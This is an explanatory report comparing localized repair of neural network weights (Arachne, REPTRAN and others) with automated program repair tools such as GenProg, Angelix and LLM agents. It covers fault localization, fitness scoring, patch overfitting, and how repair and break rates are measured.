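# Localized repair of neural networks compared with automated program repair

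## What does it mean to repair a program or a neural network?

Automated program repair is a field of software engineering that develops tools to correct faulty programs with little or no human help. Such a tool finds a suspicious place in the source code, generates a change there and runs tests on the result. Researchers have applied the same approach to neural networks, the systems behind most of today's artificial intelligence. When a trained network makes a particular mistake, such as taking a stop sign for a speed limit sign, its developers can retrain it or repair it locally. Retraining means training all the weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour, either further or from scratch. Localized repair means changing a small, chosen part of the network to correct the mistake and leaving the rest alone.

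### Programs, tests and patches

A program is a set of written instructions. Programmers check it with tests, each of which pairs an input with the output the program should give. A test fails when the actual output differs from the expected one. A collection of tests is called a test suite.

*Automated Program Repair*, a 2019 review article by Claire Le Goues, Michael Pradel and Abhik Roychoudhury, explains the field with a short function that takes the three side lengths of a triangle and returns its type. Several tests fail because line six, which decides whether a triangle is isosceles, contains a wrong condition. The right condition is that any two sides are equal, or in code `a == b || b == c || a == c`. A patch is the change that a repair makes, which here is replacing the wrong condition with the right one. In general, the task is to find a small change that makes a program pass every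 test in its suite when it currently fails at least one. The change should be small because developers prefer simple patches to complicated ones.

The failing tests reveal the bug, while the passing tests record behaviour that the patch should preserve. But a test suite is only a sample of what the programmer wants. *Automated Program Repair* gives an extreme example in which a tool produces a function that looks up the answer for each triangle in the suite, such as returning "isosceles" when the sides are exactly 2, 2 and 3. This function could pass all the tests but would be useless for any other triangle.

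### Networks, weights and training

A neural network's behaviour comes from many simple computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its adjustable weights, adds the products to another adjustable number, the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. For example, a neuron with inputs 0.5 and 0.2, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.1 computes a sum of 0.9. A common activation function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so this neuron passes 0.9 to the next layer. Aalto University's *Basics of neural networks* explains that activation functions help a network capture nonlinear patterns. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

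Nobody writes the weights by hand. In the case of handwritten digits, as 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* points out, the developers never supply specific instructions for telling a 3 from an 8. They supply many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weights. The usual procedure is gradient descent. It runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, a number that is larger the further the outputs are from the correct ones. A calculation called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and gives each weight a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

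new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 3, a weight of 2 becomes 1.97. Training repeats this update many times.

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network, usually with new data. Developers can update all the weights, or freeze most of them and train only a chosen part.

Even a modest neural network has millions of weights. In *REPTRAN*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) repaired an image classifier built as a transformer, the design also used in large language models. They worked on two weight matrices near the end of the network, which together hold about 4.7 million weights. In their main experiment, they changed 472 of these weights, or 0.01%.

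### The steps both kinds of repair share

*A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024) divides program repair into fault localization, patch generation and patch validation. Before these three steps, someone must collect the cases. In *Arachne*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) followed the same four steps to repair a neural network.

1. **Collect failing and passing cases.** For a program these are tests. For a network they are labelled inputs that it gets wrong or right, which Sohn and colleagues call negative and positive inputs.
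2. **Choose where to change.** This step is localization. The number of possible edits to a real program is enormous, and *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) explains that most repair tools rely on localization to narrow it down. The guiding idea is that a faulty element has more to do with the failing cases than with the passing ones. Arachne applies it to weights, and selects those with a strong effect on the negative inputs and a weak effect on the positive ones.
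3. **Generate a change.** For a program the patch is edited code. Older tools find it by trying out many variants or by solving logical constraints, and newer ones ask a language model: Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, cover 66 systems of this newer sort. For a network the patch is a set of new numerical values.
4. **Check it.** The tool runs the changed program or network on the collected cases, and if the result is poor it goes back and generates another change.

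The two fields differ in what they count as a successful repair. A program repair tool normally looks for a patch that passes every test. Many network repair methods accept a patch that corrects a good share of the failures and breaks few of the correct answers, so researchers report their results as percentages.

### Four responses to a network's mistake

A developer who finds a systematic mistake in a network can respond in four ways.

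The most thorough way to repair a neural network, and the most demanding, is to retrain it from scratch on better data. *PRUNE* (2025) notes that retraining can be very expensive, and that it is impossible when it requires the original training data but those data are private or the network came from a third party.

Fine-tuning all the weights means continuing to train the existing network on data that better represent the failure. FSGMix, for example, estimates what the failing inputs have in common, uses that estimate to make two altered copies of each training image, and fine-tunes the network on the enlarged dataset. The common methods for correcting language models after training are also of this type. Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, object that these methods tend to update every weight, including those unrelated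 to the problem, which can harm performance on other tasks.

Fine-tuning part of a network uses the same gradient descent but changes only selected weights. I-REPAIR, for example, uses gradients to find the weights that affect the network's output more on failing inputs than on inputs it handles correctly, and trains only those weights. In a language model, the selected part may be a few layers.

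A developer can also edit or remove chosen weights without further training. Arachne tries many candidate sets of values and keeps the best. Other methods compute the values with a solver. Pruning deletes weights or whole neurons. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) mentions a related method that leaves the weights unchanged and holds the outputs of faulty neurons constant.

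In this report, retraining means training anew or fine-tuning all the weights, and localized repair means fine-tuning a part of the network or editing chosen weights. Other work groups the methods differently. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they act on the whole model, on layers or on neurons. Li and Wang place all retraining and fine-tuning in one family and weight modification in another, and add "network patching", which attaches extra components to the network. Sohn and colleagues compare Arachne with a "retraining baseline" that trains only the weights picked out by localization and freezes the rest. In this report's terms, that baseline is fine-tuning of a part, so the comparison is between two localized repairs.

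Repairing the code or settings that control training is different from changing the weights of an already trained model. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) makes this distinction, and You and colleagues leave repairs to the training code or settings out of their study because of it.

Localized repair is sometimes, but not always, faster than methods that adjust the whole network. You et al. timed 16 methods on tasks that included repairing a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On that classifier, Apricot, a whole-model method that trains 20 additional networks to guide its adjustments, took 227 hours. Arachne, a localized method, took about 19 minutes, while FSGMix, which fine-tunes the entire network, took 13 minutes.

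### Repair rate and break rate

Two percentages describe the outcome of a repair:

- repair rate = targeted failures that are correct after the repair ÷ all targeted failures
- break rate = previously correct inputs that are wrong after the repair ÷ all previously correct inputs

Both depend on which inputs are counted. The repair set contains the failing and correct inputs available to the repair method. The held-out set contains inputs used in neither training nor repair. For instance, Ishimoto and colleagues divided the 60,000 images in the CIFAR-100 dataset into 40,000 for training, 10,000 for repair and 10,000 held out.

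*Example: a road-sign classifier*

A developer tests a classifier on 10,000 held-out images, and it labels 9,000 of them correctly. Its 1,000 mistakes include 40 stop signs that it labels as speed limits. The developer repairs this failure using other images, then tests the classifier on the same 10,000 again. It now labels 30 of the 40 stop signs correctly, a repair rate of 75%, but mislabels 90 of the 9,000 images it previously got right, a break rate of 1%.

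The percentages look excellent, but the patch corrected only 30 of the 40 targeted images and broke 90 others. If the targeted failure had covered 400 images, the same percentages would have meant 300 corrected and 90 broken.

The imbalance is common in practice, because a well-trained network has far more correct answers than failures of any one type. In the best result that Ishimoto and colleagues report, the repair rate was 95.2% and the break rate 0.9%. The targeted failure, a confusion between two particular classes, had 21 cases in the held-out set, so the patch corrected about 20 images. The network had been right on about 9,118 others, and the patch broke roughly 82 of these. Ishimoto and colleagues consider such a trade-off reasonable, but that depends on how much worse the original mistake was than the new ones. Correcting a misread stop sign may justify the new errors, and Sohn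 and colleagues suggest that some errors, such as those caused by gender bias, may deserve correction even if overall accuracy falls. Neither percentage includes mistakes outside the target that the patch also corrects, so overall accuracy needs a separate figure.

Papers can also use different denominators. You et al. print a formula for the repair rate that divides by all test inputs, which would turn the 75% in the example into 0.3%. They cannot have used this formula for their own results, because they report a repair rate above 70% for a network that was wrong on only 2.1% of its test inputs before repair.

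Researchers measure the repair rate on held-out inputs because, as with the triangle function, a patch may work only for the cases used to build it. When Sohn and colleagues repaired a classifier that mistook cats for dogs, the patches corrected on average 83% of the failures in the repair set and 71% of those in unseen images. Most of the benefit carried over in this case, but users of the network would experience the lower rate.

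The break rate should also be measured on held-out inputs. Methods such as Arachne score each candidate patch partly by how many correct inputs in the repair set stay correct, so the search favours patches that spare those inputs and may do more damage to others. Choosing the best of many patches by their results on the held-out set would cause a similar problem, because that set would then have influenced the repair. You et al. found that some earlier evaluations had used part of the test data for the repair itself. Their own study used a repair set, a validation set for choosing between candidates, and a test set for the final measurement.

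### Two questions about any repair

Software engineers assess a fix and its side effects separately. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, distinguish tests that reproduce the reported bug from regression tests, which check that other behaviour has not changed. They recommend reporting the two results separately because a patch can pass one group of tests and fail the other. They also distinguish the checks that a tool could use while searching for a patch from the evidence reserved for the final assessment, which serves the same purpose as a held-out set for a neural network.

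The first question about a localized repair of a neural network is whether it also fixes unseen cases of the same failure. The held-out repair rate measures this if the held-out cases are examples of that failure and there are enough of them for a percentage to be meaningful.

A repair must also be judged by what else it changes. This is especially important for networks because a small patch can have a large effect. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that changing a single weight can affect a network's output globally. The break rate covers only part of this, the correct answers on ordinary inputs that become wrong. A repaired network could have a low break rate and still have become easier to mislead with slightly altered images, or less accurate for one group of people than for another.

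## How does automated program repair produce a patch, and how often is the patch wrong?

GenProg repairs C programs with an approach called generate-and-validate. It produces many candidate patches, runs the tests on each one and stops when a candidate passes them all. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced GenProg in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009). Much of the later research on automated program repair builds on it or re-examines its results, and Sohn and colleagues drew on its design for Arachne, their repair method for neural networks.

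### How GenProg repairs a short function

Weimer and colleagues illustrate the method with a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. A simplified version looks like this:

```
1   gcd(a, b):
2     if a is 0:
3       print b
4     while b is not 0:
5       if a > b:
6         a = a - b
7       else:
8         b = b - a
9     print a
10    exit
```

When `a` is 0, the answer is `b`, and line 3 prints it correctly. But the function then enters the loop on line 4 and subtracts 0 from `b` forever. Two tests are enough for the example. `gcd(0, 55)` should print 55 and stop, but it currently fails. `gcd(1071, 1029)` should print 21, and it passes.

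GenProg first localizes the fault by recording which statements run during each test. Line 3 runs only in the failing test, so it receives a weight of 1. Lines 2, 4, 5 and 8 run in both tests and receive a weight of 0.01. Lines 6, 9 and 10 run only in the passing test and receive a weight of 0, so GenProg never changes them, although it may copy them to another place. Without the information from passing tests, GenProg failed to repair this function in every trial.

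GenProg then generates changes using genetic programming, a search method modelled on biological evolution. It keeps a population of 40 variants of the program and edits statements at random, favouring those with high weights. An edit can delete a statement, insert a copy of another statement after it, or swap the two. Every statement it inserts comes from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a program that lacks a necessary check in one place often contains a similar check in another.

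In this case, the fix is to insert a copy of the `exit` on line 10 after line 3. GenProg cannot identify this fix in advance, so it chooses edits at random. It edits line 3 with a probability of 0.06, chooses insertion one time in three, and picks `exit` from the ten statements it counts in the original C code. The chance of making this exact edit in one attempt is therefore about 0.06 × 1/3 × 1/10, or 1 in 500.

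GenProg then compiles each variant, runs the tests and computes a score called the fitness:

fitness = 1 × (originally passing tests that the variant passes) + 10 × (originally failing tests that the variant passes)

The unpatched function scores 1. A variant that only prints `b` and exits scores 10, because it passes the `gcd(0, 55)` test but prints 1029 instead of 21 in the other. A variant that passes both tests scores 11. Variants with higher scores are more likely to survive into the next generation. There, GenProg joins the first part of one variant to the second part of another and edits them again. About a third of the variants in the 2009 experiments did not compile and scored zero.

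The search ends when a variant passes every test or after a set number of generations. A successful variant often contains useless edits. In the example, GenProg might also insert `a = a - b` after the new `exit`, where it would never run. A final step therefore discards every change not needed to pass the tests, leaving a one-line patch. Weimer and colleagues ran 100 trials on this function, and 54 produced a repair. The successful trials took 149 seconds on average.

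Without the passing test, the suite would have contained only `gcd(0, 55)`, and the variant that prints `b` and exits would have counted as a complete repair.

### From small programs to 105 real bugs

*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes a flaw in nullhttpd, a small web server. One part of the server's code checks the message length declared by the client, but another part does not, so an attacker can send a negative length and take control of the machine. GenProg's five-line patch sends the data through the part with the check, while the human developers added a check to the faulty function. Both patches fix the flaw and keep the server working.

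That result depended on a test for POST requests, the type of request that carries the data. When Weimer and colleagues removed this test, GenProg produced a patch that disabled POST requests. Several of its other patches removed features too. One stopped the PHP interpreter from replacing single characters in a string, and another removed a code formatter's handling of C comments. Le Goues and colleagues defend some of these patches as emergency measures, comparing them to the restricted "safe mode" that administrators use when they discover a vulnerability. They acknowledge that disabling a feature could do harm in other settings.

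Later the same year, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues published a larger evaluation, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*. They searched the version histories of eight open-source C programs for changes that had made a failing test pass. This gave them 105 defects that human developers had considered worth fixing, in programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests.

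They also improved GenProg. The new version stored each variant as a short list of edits instead of a copy of the whole program. It inserted a statement only where the variables it used were available, which reduced the share of variants that failed to compile from 32% to under 10%. To save time, it first ran each variant on all the failing tests and a random tenth of the suite, then ran the full suite only on the most promising variants. On the earlier benchmark programs, the new version found repairs 68% more often.

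GenProg reported repairs for 55 of the 105 defects. A successful repair took 96 minutes on average, and the whole experiment cost $403 in rented computing time, or $7.32 per repair. The tool did worse when the human fix changed many files and when localization produced a long list of suspicious statements. It could repair 71 defects when given the locations and code that the human developers had used. Better localization would therefore have helped, but even with these hints GenProg could not repair about a third of the defects.

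The figure of 55 is based on patches that passed the tests. Le Goues and colleagues compared two of them closely with the human fixes and left evaluating the quality of all 318 distinct patches for later. One of the two involved how Python reads a two-digit year. The human developer had deleted 17 lines of code, along with a table and a setting that only those lines used. GenProg deleted the same 17 lines but left the unused table in memory, so its patch was equally correct but less tidy.

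### How many of the repairs were correct?

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every available test, and overfitting if it is plausible but fails on behaviour that the tests did not cover. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-ran the patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They found that most of the 55 repairs, which should all have been plausible, were not. They then examined every plausible patch to see whether it corrected the defect.

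| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Incorrect share of plausible patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 95% |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 91% |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 89% |

The drop from 414 patches to 110 was due to faulty testing. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked that the program exited without reporting an error, but not that it produced the right image. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter. A patch that crashed the interpreter could therefore crash the test script too, and the system recorded this as a success.

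With proper checking, GenProg had plausible patches for 18 of the 105 defects and correct patches for two. Qi and colleagues had to judge correctness themselves, but they also wrote a new test for each incorrect patch to demonstrate its fault. They point out that 36 of the defects were deliberate changes in what the program does rather than bugs.

Most of the plausible patches simply removed functionality, including 104 of GenProg's 110. Typically, the test that exposed the fault was the only one that used the faulty feature, so deleting the feature let the program pass the whole suite. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another deleted a faulty safety check in libtiff, which brought back an old vulnerability that let attackers run code remotely.

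To show how little the complicated search had achieved, Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that can only remove functionality. It deletes statements, forces a condition to always be true or always be false, or makes a function return early. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three, at least as many of each as any of the other tools. Its patches may still help a programmer, because they often point to the code that needs changing.

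Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those as well, it produced none.

They suggest two explanations. The first is that GenProg could not have produced a correct patch in most cases, because the necessary code did not exist anywhere in the program. SPR, a later tool with a wider range of edits, had correct patches for 20 defects in its search space, and only three of those patches were in GenProg's. The second is that the fitness score usually could not show whether the search was getting closer to a patch, because most defects had a single failing test, which a variant either passed or failed. RSRepair, which tries edits at random with no fitness score, reportedly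 found patches faster than GenProg. Stronger tests can therefore reject bad patches, but they do not help a tool find correct patches that it is unable to produce.

### Measuring overfitting with a second test suite

Judging patches by hand is slow and does not show how far a wrong patch is from a right one. Smith, Barr and colleagues measured this distance in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015) by repairing programs with one test suite and evaluating the patches with an independent, held-out one.

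The study's dataset contains 998 faulty versions of six small programs, written by students in an introductory course. Each program has two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment description. The tool KLEE generated most of the other by analysing a correct solution and trying to cover every branch of its code. In the main experiment, the repair tools saw only the instructor's tests. They attempted to repair 778 faulty programs, using between a quarter and all of those tests, and made 20 attempts on each program with each proportion of the tests.

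GenProg found a patch for 60% of the programs. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 69%. For RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair, the median was 75% and the mean was 72%. These medians and means are percentages of tests passed, so they do not mean that three-quarters of the patches were correct.

The tools produced better patches when they had more of the test suite to work with. The source of the tests also mattered. When the two suites swapped roles, so that the tools worked from the generated tests and the patches were checked against the instructor's tests, the patches did much worse. This suggests that relying on automatically generated tests is risky, even when they cover all the code.

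When a program already passed most of its tests, RSRepair was more likely to break behaviour checked by the held-out suite than to correct it, and GenProg brought little improvement. A nearly correct program, like a well-trained neural network, has more working behaviour for a bad patch to break. Making GenProg's patches smaller by removing unnecessary edits did not reduce overfitting.

The students' own corrections often overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. But the students were beginners, and the instructor's versions of the programs were only 13 to 24 lines long. The study is therefore better evidence of how overfitting arises than of how often it would occur in professional software.

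### Constraint-based repair

GenProg generates a patch first and then checks whether it works. Constraint-based repair, also called semantics-based or synthesis-based repair, uses the tests to work out what the new code must do and then constructs it with a solver. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) explain the process for a tool called Angelix in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*.

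Angelix also begins with localization, but it looks for a suspicious expression, such as the condition in an `if` statement, rather than a whole statement. It replaces the expression with an unknown value and runs the program on a test. Once the unknown affects the computation, Angelix uses symbolic execution, tracking formulas that contain the unknown instead of calculating with particular numbers. It uses these formulas to find which values would lead to the expected output. A solver then combines variables, operators and constants into an expression that gives those values.

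Suppose a test requires the expression to equal 1 when x = 1 and y = 2, and the solver may use x, y and a minus sign. Both `y - x` and `x` meet the requirement, but when x = 3 and y = 10, the first gives 7 and the second gives 3. The test does not show which is right, so Angelix prefers the one most like the original code. If the original was `x - y`, it chooses `y - x`, which keeps the minus sign.

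By default, Angelix starts with only two tests, at least one of them failing, because too many would overwhelm the solver. It then checks the resulting patch on the full test suite. If any test fails, it adds that test to the requirements and tries again.

Unlike GenProg's approach, this one can write an expression that appears nowhere else in the program, and it is less random. But by default Angelix changes only conditions and the values assigned to variables, with the option of adding a new condition around an existing statement.

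Constraint-based repair does not avoid overfitting, because its requirements come from the same incomplete tests. Le and colleagues evaluated Angelix and several alternative solvers on the student programs and on a collection from programming contests, again using a second test suite, and found that these tools also produced overfitting patches. This may be because a solver returns the first expression that meets the requirements. Results on larger programs were also poor. In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) cite an earlier study of three tools for Java, one of them constraint-based. Together, the tools produced plausible patches for 47 bugs, but correct patches for only nine of them.

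### Incomplete fixing and regression introduction

Yu and colleagues distinguish two ways an overfitting patch can be wrong. In incomplete fixing, the patch corrects the program's behavior on some, but not all, of the inputs it originally handled incorrectly. In regression introduction, the patch breaks the program's behavior on some inputs it originally handled correctly. A single patch can do both. For a neural network, the corresponding measurements are the repair rate and the break rate on held-out inputs.

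One of their examples is a function that should return x + 1 for whole numbers from 1 to 7 and x − 1 for all others. Because of a faulty condition, it returns x − 1 for 5, 6 and 7 as well. Two different sets of tests could lead a solver to two different overfitting patches:

- The condition "x is greater than 0 and less than 7" corrects 5 and 6 but leaves 7 wrong. This is incomplete fixing.
- The condition "x is greater than 0 and less than 10" corrects all three faulty inputs but breaks 8 and 9. This is regression introduction.

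More tests could rule out both conditions, and tools can generate tests automatically. But each new test needs a correct expected output, and the difficulty of determining it is called the oracle problem. Tools usually run the existing program and record its output as the expected one. This is reasonable when the program is correct, but here it has a bug. The recorded output for x = 8 would be 7, which is correct, but for x = 5 it would be 4, which is the mistake that needs repair.

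Yu and colleagues developed UnsatGuided to filter out such tests. It adds the generated tests one at a time and runs the solver after each. If the solver can no longer find a patch within a time limit, the new test probably contradicts the human-written ones, and UnsatGuided discards it.

This works well against regressions. Suppose the solver has produced the condition with "less than 10". The human-written tests require the right answers for 1 and 7, and the solver has too few components to build a condition that includes both numbers but excludes 5. UnsatGuided therefore rejects the misleading test for x = 5. It keeps the valid test for x = 8, which forces the solver to correct the patch by changing the condition to "less than 8".

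Incomplete fixing is harder to prevent. If the current condition is "less than 7", a generated test for x = 7 expects the old, wrong answer of 6. The incomplete patch gives the same answer, so UnsatGuided finds no contradiction and keeps the test, which requires the remaining wrong behavior. Tests for inputs that already worked are valid, but they don't show what the program should do on inputs that trigger the bug.

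The experiments supported this analysis. Yu and colleagues applied the method to Nopol, a constraint-based tool for Java, on a benchmark of 224 bugs. The method reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs assessed for this problem and left already correct patches intact, but it had minimal effect on incomplete fixing. In an earlier version of the work, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), Yu, Martinez and colleagues also tried generated tests with a Java version of GenProg. When the tool found several plausible patches, they chose the one that failed the fewest generated tests. This sometimes changed which patch they selected, but rarely replaced a wrong patch with a correct one.

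Preserving old behaviour is easier than extending a fix to new cases of the same bug. The existing program can provide the expected outputs for old behaviour, but the correct outputs for new cases must come from a person or some other source.

### Patches written by language models

A language model can get some of that knowledge from sources other than tests, such as the bug report, comments and function names. Many current repair tools are agents, in which a language model works in a loop with file search, an editor and a command line. The agent localizes the bug by reading the report and searching the repository for relevant code, then edits the code and often runs tests before it submits a patch. It can write code that appears nowhere in the program, which removes the restriction that kept GenProg from producing most correct patches.

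SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, is a common benchmark for these agents. The agent receives the report and the code but not the tests that came with the human fix. The benchmark then runs those tests to check that the problem is gone and that selected older behaviour still works. Passing is therefore stronger evidence of a correct patch than it was for GenProg, which had access to all the tests during its search.

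Passing a benchmark's tests does not guarantee that a patch is correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined patches from three agents that had passed the benchmark. They found that 7.8% of the patches failed when they ran all of the project's own tests, because the benchmark runs only the test files that the human fix had changed. They also generated new tests to compare each patch with the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently on some input. A difference is not necessarily an error, since an issue report may allow more than one solution, but more than a quarter of the differing patches they inspected were definitely wrong. They estimated that the agents' reported success rates were about six percentage points too high.

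METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of SWE-bench projects to review patches that agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reported that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned style and code quality, so this figure is not an overfitting rate. The agents also had no chance to revise their patches after review, whereas human contributors would.

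These figures are a better guide to current rates than the figures of around 90% from 2015, although the agents in both studies are older than today's best models. Human developers also make mistakes, and Le Goues and colleagues cite a survey in which 14% to 24% of operating-system fixes were incorrect.

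## How does Arachne search for better weights?

Arachne follows the same plan as GenProg, but its patch is a list of new weight values instead of a list of edits. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) presented a first version that could change only weights in the last layer. The 2023 version (Sohn et al., 2023) can change weights throughout the network. The description and results below are for the 2023 version unless stated otherwise.

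### Choosing the weights

Arachne computes two quantities for every weight. The gradient loss is the size of the weight's gradient, ignoring its sign:

gradient loss = |∂L/∂w|

Here L is the loss and w is the weight. A large value means a small change in the weight would change the loss a lot, so Arachne treats the weight as partly responsible for the mistake.

The forward impact measures how much the weight contributes to the network's answer. Suppose the weight wᵢⱼ connects neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. Let oᵢ be the average output of neuron i, oⱼ the output of neuron j, and O the final output of the network. Then:

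forward impact = (oᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ) × ∂O/∂oⱼ

The part in brackets is the weight's share of the total input to neuron j. The other factor is how fast the final output changes with j's output. If three connections contribute 2, 1 and 1 to j's input, the weight on the first has a share of 0.5. If the final output rises by 0.4 for each unit of j's output, the forward impact of that weight is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

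Arachne computes both quantities on the failing inputs and again on an equally large random sample of correct inputs. It then combines the results into a ratio:

score = value on failing inputs ÷ (1 + value on correct inputs)

A weight with a gradient loss of 3 on failing inputs and 2 on correct ones scores 3 ÷ (1 + 2) = 1. A weight with 2 on failing inputs and 0 on correct ones scores 2 ÷ (1 + 0) = 2, so it is the better candidate even though it affects the failures less. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also weakens the comparison between failing and correct inputs. In a well-trained network, the loss on correct inputs and its gradient are usually small, so the denominator stays close to 1 and the score depends almost entirely on the failing inputs.

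Each weight now has a gradient score and an impact score. Arachne keeps the weights that no other weight beats on both scores, a set called the Pareto front. Suppose four weights have the scores (5, 1), (3, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 4). The weight with (2, 2) drops out because (3, 3) is better on both scores, and the other three remain. The user cannot choose the size of the front. In the experiments, it contained on average about 12 weights for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 8 for a clothing classifier.

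The 2019 version used only the failing inputs to localize weights, so it had no way to avoid weights that were equally important for correct answers.

### Searching for new values

A candidate patch consists of one new value for each selected weight. Arachne searches for good candidates with differential evolution, a method designed for continuous values. The search starts with 100 candidates and draws each value from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the weights in that layer. The starting values are therefore typical of the layer but not based specifically on the original values of the selected weights.

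For each candidate, Arachne picks three others at random and builds a trial from them:

trial value = x₁ + F × (x₂ − x₃)

The x's are the values that the three candidates have for the same weight, and F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. If the values are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 and F is 0.5, the trial value is 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6. Each weight takes its trial value with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise keeps its current one. The resulting trial candidate replaces the current candidate if its fitness is at least as high. The steps are large at first, when the candidates differ widely, and shrink as the candidates become more alike. The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the best candidate stays the same for ten.

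The 2019 version used particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate moves through the space of possible values towards a mix of the best point it has visited and the best point any candidate has visited. Both methods only need to run the network and score the result, so the score can directly count corrected and broken answers. Gradient descent cannot use these counts because they change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

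### What the fitness score rewards

Arachne scores each input, then adds up the scores:

score of an input = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 1 ÷ (1 + loss)

fitness = sum of scores on originally correct inputs + α × sum of scores on originally failing inputs

The default value of α is 10, the same weighting that GenProg gives to failing tests. Suppose the loss is 1 for every wrong answer, so each wrong answer scores 0.5. Fixing one failure raises its score by 0.5 and the fitness by 10 × 0.5 = 5, while breaking one correct input lowers the fitness by 0.5. A patch that fixes one failure therefore improves the fitness only if it breaks fewer than ten correct inputs.

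The score also gives partial credit, which GenProg's did not. A failing input whose loss falls from 3 to 1 moves from a score of 0.25 to 0.5 and adds 2.5 to the fitness, although its answer is still wrong. This helps guide the search, but the same 2.5 would offset the drop in fitness from breaking five correct inputs, even if nothing had been repaired.

Lowering α makes the patch more conservative. When Sohn and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-10 model that confused cats with dogs, α = 10 raised accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points and lowered it on dogs by 37, while α = 1 changed each by less than six points.

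### Can Arachne find a damaged weight?

Localization is hard to test on natural mistakes, because nobody knows which weights are at fault. Sohn and colleagues therefore picked a weight at random from those with an above-average effect on the output, and added noise to it until at least 0.1% of the test inputs received a different label. Then they checked how high Arachne ranked that weight. They did this 30 times for each of three small networks, trained on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (German road signs).

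The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that the damaged weight ranks above another weight chosen at random. A random ranking would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Arachne scored 0.995 on CIFAR-10, 0.995 on clothing and 1.000 on road signs, compared with 0.988, 0.924 and 1.000 for ranking by gradient loss alone. Arachne's fuller method helped most on the clothing network, where the damage was subtlest, changing only 0.17% of the answers on average.

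These scores don't show that Arachne usually selects the damaged weight. The clothing network has 784 inputs, 100 neurons and 10 outputs, which makes 79,400 weights. If the ranking covered all of them, a score of 0.9945 means that roughly 440 weights ranked above the damaged one on average. Arachne changes about eight weights in this network, so it may often have left out the damaged one, although a few poor runs could also account for the average. A natural mistake may not come from a single weight anyway, as Sohn and colleagues expect several weights to contribute to it jointly.

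### Random mistakes and mistakes of one type

In the first test on natural mistakes, Sohn and colleagues selected a random tenth of each network's wrong answers and ran Arachne on them. It repaired 10.8% of the selected failures for CIFAR-10, 8.7% for clothing and 13.0% for road signs. Among all the failures, including those Arachne had not used, the rates were 7.4%, 4.2% and 6.9%.

The paper gives two break rates for CIFAR-10, 0.3% in the text and 3.1% in a table. The other figures show that 3.1% is right, so the patches broke slightly more answers than they repaired. The network was correct on about 7,250 of the 10,000 test images and wrong on 2,750. Repairing 7.4% of the failures adds about 204 correct answers, while breaking 3.1% of the correct answers removes about 225. The net loss of around 20 agrees, after allowing for rounding, with the reported average loss of 14.4. A break rate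 of 0.3% would have removed only 22 and produced a gain of about 180.

Arachne's results depended on which weights it changed. When it used weights chosen by gradient loss alone, it repaired 13.6% of the CIFAR-10 failures, but the network lost 103 correct answers overall. With randomly chosen weights, it repaired 1.7% and barely changed the network.

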